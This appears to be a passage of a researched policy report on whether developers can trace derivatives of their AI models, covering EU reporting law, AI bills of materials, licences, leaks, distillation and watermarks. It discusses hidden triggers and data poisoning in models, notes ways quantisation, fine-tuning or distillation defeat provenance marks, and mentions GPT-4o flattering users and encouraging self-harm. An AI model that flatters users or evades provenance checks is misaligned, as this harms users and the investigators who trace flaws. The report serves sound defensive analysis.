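The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, such as phone apps and doorbell cameras. It would not normally cover a model that an insurer runs only for its own staff. The full rules apply from December 2027 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

Manufacturers will then have to draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. It must cover at least the top-level components, which the product uses directly. In the invented travel app, `phrases.dat` is a top-level component but the Qwen2 model behind it is not, so the app maker could list the file and leave out Qwen2. It is also debatable whether weights belong on the list at all, because the Act defines software as computer code.

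Manufacturers do not have to publish these lists, but authorities can request them. Authorities can also collect the lists for a whole category of products to assess how dependent the EU is on particular components. If manufacturers recorded base models, authorities could use this power to count the phone apps built on Qwen2.

The Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever makes or maintains that component. Alibaba might therefore hear from the travel app's maker, but only if the maker found a flaw in Qwen2.

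### Reports since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

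The reports go through an online platform described in the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing a product.

The reporting duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. This could help with old devices whose models nobody updates. But manufacturers do not have to search their past products for problems, and the deadlines start only when they learn of one, for example from a customer or a news report.

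### Is bad behaviour a vulnerability?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A hidden trigger fits this definition well because an attacker could use it to make the travel app leak information. The AI Act supports this reading by listing the poisoning of training data and pre-trained models among the attacks on "AI specific vulnerabilities".

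A model's tendency to write insecure code is harder to classify. The attacker exploits the program that a customer wrote with the model's help, and the coding tool itself may work as its maker designed it. The definition seems to fit the customer's program better, though a lawyer could argue that the tool has a flaw that leads to attacks. If a medical chatbot gives dangerously wrong answers and no attacker is involved, its maker probably has no vulnerability to report under this Act.

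A manufacturer does not have to report even a hidden trigger until somebody uses it. According to TechTarget, the duty excludes routine bugs and vulnerabilities that the manufacturer patched before anyone exploited them. The reports will therefore identify a few products after an attack but will not help a developer find the others beforehand.

### An AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials extends the software list to models and datasets. Its two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. The travel app's maker could describe its fine-tune with this shortened CycloneDX entry:

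```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "phrases",
  "version": "1.2",
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "modelArchitecture": "Qwen2" }
  },
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct"
    }]
  }
}
```

*Minimum Elements*, a proposal for software that checks such files, matches the type, name and model card fields, among others, to official guidance. The `pedigree` field contains the parent, and `purl` is a standard identifier for software packages. A complete entry would also include a hash of the model file and the exact revision of the parent, because a hub name can pass to a new owner.

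Suppose a phone company has these files for every app it installs on its phones. To find derivatives of the Qwen2 model, a program would open each file, pick out the models and compare the identifiers under `ancestors` with the one for Qwen2. It would also have to look up the ancestors' own parents. This table shows what it might find for five invented apps:

| App | True origin of its model | Parent entered | Result of the search |
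|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Qwen2 | Qwen2 | Found |
| Translation | Qwen2 | A republished copy of Qwen2 | Found only if the copy's own parent is on record |
| Notes | Qwen2 | None | Missed |
| Recipes | Qwen2 | "Unknown" | Missed, but the phone company can ask the supplier |
| Calendar | Trained from scratch | None | Correctly left out |

The search gives the same result for the notes app, which is exposed, and the calendar app, which is not. The architecture field might help, but the notes app's supplier could have left that blank too. If suppliers had to write "none" or "unknown" instead of leaving a field blank, the phone company could at least tell which of them to ask.

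### Voluntary guidance and early adoption

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of recommended contents for an AI bill of materials. The list includes a model's lineage, such as the predecessor that a company fine-tuned. But the group put lineage in a general description, along with the model's abilities and limitations, instead of giving it a separate field. A company could therefore follow the guidance by writing a paragraph that a program cannot reliably search. The guidance also uses one term for the parents of fine-tunes and distilled models, so a search could mix the two.

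The guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on software lists (2026) applies to all software but does not specify which additional fields AI systems need.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make a better proposal for tracing in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They propose a separate lineage field, which they call critical for tracing newly found risks. They also want suppliers to mark missing information as a "known unknown". They argue that the G7 list undermines the idea of a minimum because none of its 48 fields is mandatory.

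There is some evidence that organisations are adopting AI bills of materials, but no good count of how many. Friedman and Leiserson describe practical use as "nascent". They report that several companies sell tools for creating these lists and that at least two open-source projects provide such tools. They also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such lists internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements.

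Companies may also be unprepared for their legal duties. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act. Greenbone sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but it did not conduct the survey.

### Licences that require a name

Some developers' licences require companies to name the base model. The Kimi K2.5 licence, quoted in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, covers commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These products must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in their user interface, even if they use a derivative. Moonshot AI's licence file for the earlier Kimi K2 has the same clause with the older name.

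The clause leaves out smaller products and does not require anyone to notify Moonshot. It is also hard to enforce when a company hides its base model, because Moonshot has to find out that its model was used before it can complain, as Cursor's launch of Composer 2 showed.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot should therefore know who its largest hosts are. It would not automatically know which of their customers had private fine-tunes, but it could ask the hosts to forward a warning.

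Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires attribution from companies of any revenue. A company that distributes the model or a derivative, or offers a product containing either, must display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. If it distributes a model that it trained with Llama or Llama's outputs, that model's name must start with "Llama". Anyone can search for these words, but "Built with Llama" does not specify a version, and the naming rule also covers distilled models. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need Meta's permission to use it.

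The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences require much less. A company that distributes a copy has to include the licence text and keep certain notices, but it does not have to display the base model's name to users or notify the developer. If the company only runs the model on its own servers, it distributes no copy, so it has no notice to include. The audit of AI applications described earlier found that companies often fail to meet even the requirement to include the licence text and notices.

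### A government register and a public index

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. The form has fields for a model's name and version, so somebody tracing a flaw in Llama could search the public register for that name and contact the departments responsible. But the register does not cover private companies, and a department that buys a chatbot may know only the name its contractor gave the model.

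The European Open Source AI Index, which isn't run by a government, has the same limitation. In its entry *Kimi K2.5*, the field for the model's base is marked only "undefined", so a reader cannot tell whether the model has no parent or nobody filled in the field. The index also covers only models, not the products that contain them.

### Cost, secrecy and small developers

Companies can object that detailed records cost money, and the G7's 48 fields would be a lot of work for a small app maker. Friedman and Leiserson reply that agreeing on minimum contents would make the work cheaper, because software could fill in many fields automatically. They recommend starting with a short list and expanding it later. Tracing a flaw requires very few of the fields. A company that fine-tunes a model knows which base model it chose, so recording the base model's identifier should take seconds, although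 reconstructing the history of an old merge could take days.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial models come from suppliers that treat training data and lineage as secret. They suggest that a customer could instead ask the supplier for a certificate or an answer to a specific question. In US procurement, contractors already have to certify that they do not use hardware from three named Chinese companies. An authority could similarly require every AI supplier to know what is in its products and to say, when asked, whether a particular flawed model is among them. Cursor could then have kept Kimi's name private until somebody found a flaw in Kimi. The authority would still need to know which suppliers to ask, and the answers would be only as reliable as the suppliers' records.

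The Commission says its one-third threshold is partly meant to spare small developers much of the paperwork when they build on existing models. The July 2026 amendments also let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for high-risk systems. These limits are sensible for a duty to document an entire model, but recording only the parent would be much less work, and the threshold currently exempts large insurers as well as students from doing even that. A law could require companies to record the parent of any model in a commercial product, regardless of how much they trained it, and exempt hobby projects.

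## Can closed services list every derivative, and open-weight developers none?

Few laws make companies report which base model they used, so a developer's ability to list its model's derivatives depends mostly on how much control it keeps over the weights. A closed service can list every derivative of its model only under certain conditions, which it does not always meet. An open-weight developer can list some derivatives, but probably not all of them.

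### The case for closed services

The argument that a closed service can list everything rests on four premises:

1. Every change to the weights happens on the service's machines.
2. Each training job leaves a record of the model it started from.
3. The service keeps those records.
4. Every request to a derivative passes through the service.

A closed service can list its derivatives mainly because it controls the weights. If nobody else has them, nobody else can make a derivative, so the service has more reason than a public hub to think its list is complete. Its job records give each model's name and parent. Control over requests lets the service check the list, since a request for a model with no job record would reveal a gap, though this control is not strictly necessary for making the list. It also lets the service switch a model off.

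OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning comes close to meeting all four conditions, but only for the models that OpenAI trains and runs itself. Microsoft makes its own fine-tunes of GPT-4o and keeps separate records of them. It needs OpenAI's agreement to make them, so OpenAI can list the companies that hold its weights and ask each one for a list of its fine-tunes. If a company refuses or keeps poor records, OpenAI still knows which part of the combined list to distrust.

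Private installations make it harder for closed developers to list every derivative. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had planned the installation with Microsoft as a shared resource for researchers at three US national laboratories. The weights have to be on the laboratory's computer, and requests from a classified network would not normally pass through OpenAI's public API. If staff fine-tuned o3, the records would probably stay on the classified network too, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has done so. OpenAI would know whom to contact about a flaw, but it would need the laboratory's help to count or correct any derivatives.

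Deleted records are less of a problem, because a service that still has a model can usually work out where it came from. OpenAI puts the base model's name in the name of each fine-tune, and it could also compare the weights. A service that stores 10,000 fine-tunes but has job records for only 9,940 could find the other 60 by matching the files against the records. If the service has deleted both the model and its record, nobody can run the model and it needs no correction. But its former owner may still be using its output, such as insecure code, and the service would need the old record to warn them.

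### Leaked weights

In late January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported. Somebody else had meanwhile posted an unquantised version. Mensch apparently left a comment that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than asking Hugging Face to remove the model.

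Before the leak, Mistral had given the model to a few selected customers and could have contacted everyone with a legitimate copy. Afterwards anyone could download and fine-tune it, which put Mistral in the same position as an open-weight developer. A leak makes a closed developer's list of derivatives incomplete, and the developer may not notice. Mensch also disclosed that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, so the leak revealed a derivative that Mistral had been supplying privately.

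In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They presumably excluded Mistral's model because the customer had obtained it legitimately. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and they note that some developers have made no public commitments on security. A closed developer can therefore be confident that its list of derivatives is complete only if it is confident that its weights are secure.

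Unauthorised use of a closed model does not have the same effect. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One member's work as a contractor for Anthropic helped them get in. People who can only send requests to a model cannot alter its weights, so they add no derivatives. They can, however, save its answers and train another model on them.

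### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillates, models trained on another model's answers, are not derivatives in the sense used here, so they do not contradict the claim that a closed service can list every derivative. They still matter to someone tracing a flaw, because they can pick up faults from those answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it believes the developers used resellers that spread their accounts across its API and other companies' cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated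 customers.

Anthropic says it identified the developers from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

These allegations come from a competitor, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so some caution is sensible. Even if every detail is right, Anthropic had a record only of the requests. It named three companies but did not list the distilled models they had made. A developer that collected answers slowly, through ordinary-looking requests, might have escaped detection.

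Public documents reveal some of these connections. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system whose AI agent reads the papers, model cards, dataset pages and code behind a model, then does the same for the models and datasets it finds there. The researchers first tried to do this by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still had no reasonably complete picture.

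ModSleuth was run on four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. A second AI model checked each reported link against its sources. The widest count was 1,654 links.

| Type of link | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a dataset | 813 | 49.2% |
| Generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data | 350 | 21.2% |
| Starting from another model's weights | 28 | 1.7% |
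| Evaluating models or comparing experimental versions | 360 | 21.8% |
| Borrowing a method | 103 | 6.2% |

Only the 28 links between weights would belong in a model tree like Hugging Face's. Some of the other links had several steps. For example, according to DR Tulu's main paper, OpenAI models generated its training data, but an appendix also mentions data from a research tool called ScholarQA. ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so Claude probably generated some of DR Tulu's training data, although a default setting does not prove which model produced a particular file.

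This kind of link may pass on some flaws but not others. A Llama model rated the educational value of web pages, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected mathematics pages for SmolLM3's training data. A bias in Llama's ratings could reach SmolLM3 this way, but a hidden trigger in Llama would be unlikely to, because Llama wrote none of the pages.

Adhikesaven and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they searched only for declared links. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 family had contributed directly to the training side of 65 other models and datasets, and the Qwen family to 167. OpenAI's fine-tuning records are unlikely to include those 65, because their makers used GPT-4's output and never had its weights. To find models distilled from its own, a closed developer therefore depends on other people's documents almost as much as an open-weight developer does.

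### The case against open weights

Anyone can copy an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and neither copying nor fine-tuning notifies the developer. The developer therefore cannot show that any list of derivatives is complete, because someone may have made one that is missing from it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can no longer observe or trace a model's use once they release the weights, and that an update works only if the people who built on the model choose to adopt it. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open releases, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

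*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have recalled its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

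A hub can remove a flawed model from its own pages. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual users with bad intentions, but people who have saved the model or uploaded it elsewhere keep their copies.

### Finding many derivatives and finding all of them

Open-weight developers can list many derivatives. Alibaba, like anyone else, can look up more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. AWS should be able to search its records for models tuned in Bedrock, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign an agreement. Scans of app stores and open Ollama servers find more derivatives, though they often leave a model's origin uncertain.

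These lists have a limit, however. Let D again be the set of all derivatives of a model, and K(P) the part that party P has on record. If n parties combine their lists and have identified every model correctly, then

|K(P₁) ∪ K(P₂) ∪ … ∪ K(Pₙ)| ≤ |D|

The left side is the number of different models on the combined list. Adding another party's list can raise this number, and with it the minimum for |D|. To show that nothing is missing, the developer would also need a maximum for |D|, and no number of partial lists provides one. A closed service has a maximum because it controls the weights. If every fine-tune comes from one of its own jobs, |D| cannot be larger than the number of models those jobs produced.

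The lack of a maximum probably matters less for very large models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Few organisations can do this for a trillion-weight model on their own machines, so more of its derivatives are likely to be hosted by cloud companies and inference providers that keep some record. Derivatives of a model small enough to run on a laptop could be almost anywhere.

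Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can also keep track of everyone who has the model. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If the partners had found a serious flaw, Z.AI could have corrected the model before publishing the weights and losing control of it.

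### What watermarks and fingerprints survive

A developer can try to mark a model before release in order to recognise its derivatives later. A watermark is a deliberate pattern in a model's weights or output. A fingerprint is a signal that links a derivative to its source, such as an odd reply that the developer has trained the model to give to a secret phrase. Researchers can also use provenance tests, which look for similarities between models and do not need a planted mark.

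Casper and colleagues review how well these methods hold up once other people can modify the model:

| Method | What an investigator examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern added while the model generates text | Output | Users can turn off the software that adds it |
| Output watermark built into the weights | Output | Quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing some weights) can make it undetectable |
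| Noise pattern spread across the weights | Weights | Some versions are hard to remove, but distillation or a combination of changes can defeat them |
| Comparison with a suspected parent | Weights or output | Merges, distillates and deliberate disguise remain difficult |

The weakness of output watermarks is serious because quantisation and fine-tuning are among the most common changes people make to open-weight models. Casper and colleagues also report that researchers have no standard test for realistic sequences of changes, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *Second Key Update* that fairly simple methods can remove or forge the marks on AI-generated content. A forged mark could lead an investigator to blame the wrong model.

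Few developers seem to use these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques. Some developers may have used them without reporting it.

Marks could be more useful to a developer that gives a model to only a few customers, because it could put a different mark in each copy. Mistral's leaked model had a watermark, which may have helped the company identify whose copy had leaked, though VentureBeat's account does not establish this.

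A mark that survived every change would help investigators identify undeclared derivatives, which they can obtain and test, but it would not lead them to an unlisted derivative on an insurer's private server. Casper and colleagues estimate that even on a public hub, Hugging Face, mapping the ancestry of all the models with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

### What outsiders and deployers can do

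An outside researcher can list far more derivatives of Qwen than of GPT-4o. The Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face have public pages, and the researcher can download most of them and test them for a flaw. OpenAI's list of fine-tunes is private. If OpenAI announced that it had corrected every fine-tune of a flawed model, the public would have to trust the claim unless an independent auditor could check the records.

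Open weights can also make the flaw easier to discover. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can audit an open-weight model for bugs and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Some research on models' internal workings is impossible without the weights. Bengio and colleagues agree that a wider pool of testers makes finding a harmful flaw more likely, but not certain. Outsiders can also find serious faults in closed models by using them, as they did with GPT-4o.

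A company that runs its own copy of a model can repair it without waiting for the developer. If the insurer with the claims model hears about a flaw in the base model, its engineers can test, retrain or replace their fine-tune, even if the base model's developer has gone out of business. A customer with a fine-tune on a closed service can test it, but has to rely on the provider to correct the base model and may lose access to the fine-tune in the meantime.

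To do this, the insurer needs capable engineers, and it needs to hear about the flaw. Its repair could also weaken the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had that effect, so the engineers would have to repeat their safety tests afterwards. A small business without engineers would be better off with a closed service that fixes the model for everyone.

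### A perfect list and no warning

A closed provider could have accurate records of all 500 fine-tunes of a flawed model, but tell nobody and leave the models running because it fears bad publicity. Its customers would be no safer than if it had kept no records.

Suppose an open-weight developer puts a voluntary registration form on its website, and all 500 people who make a derivative happen to fill it in truthfully. When the developer discovers a flaw, it emails them, and they all fix their models. The developer still has not enumerated the derivatives in the sense used here, because it cannot know whether a 501st exists.

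The people who registered are clearly better off than the closed provider's customers, since a complete list protects no one if its owner does nothing with it. A warning can also reach everyone even if the sender cannot prove that it has. But the list would let the closed provider know when it had finished. It could work through its 500 models and stop, while the open-weight developer would have to keep publishing warnings for users who might not exist.

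Real companies are less extreme. A closed provider normally has contracts and a reputation to protect, so it has reason to warn customers. An open-weight developer would probably get registrations from only a fraction of its users.

### When a closed fine-tuning service ends

A closed service can also stop making derivatives. OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning will stop making them for all customers in January 2027. OpenAI can list its customers' fine-tunes, but if customers replaced them with open-weight models on their own servers, nobody outside those companies could list the replacements.

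This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The customer who threatened on OpenAI's forum to go elsewhere stated only an intention and did not say where the new model would run.

Some customers may be able to continue with Microsoft. Others could fine-tune an open-weight model through Together AI or Tinker, either of which would have a record of the fine-tuned model at least until the customer exported the weights. Some may give up fine-tuning, as OpenAI's explanation for closing its own service implies.

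The growth of private storage on Hugging Face does not settle the question either. Delangue reported it only about three weeks after OpenAI began turning away new fine-tuning customers, and he linked it to a storage product. A survey of OpenAI's former fine-tuning customers would be better evidence, especially if it covered whether they had replaced their models and where the replacements were running. OpenAI could contact these customers directly, but an outside researcher would first have to find them.
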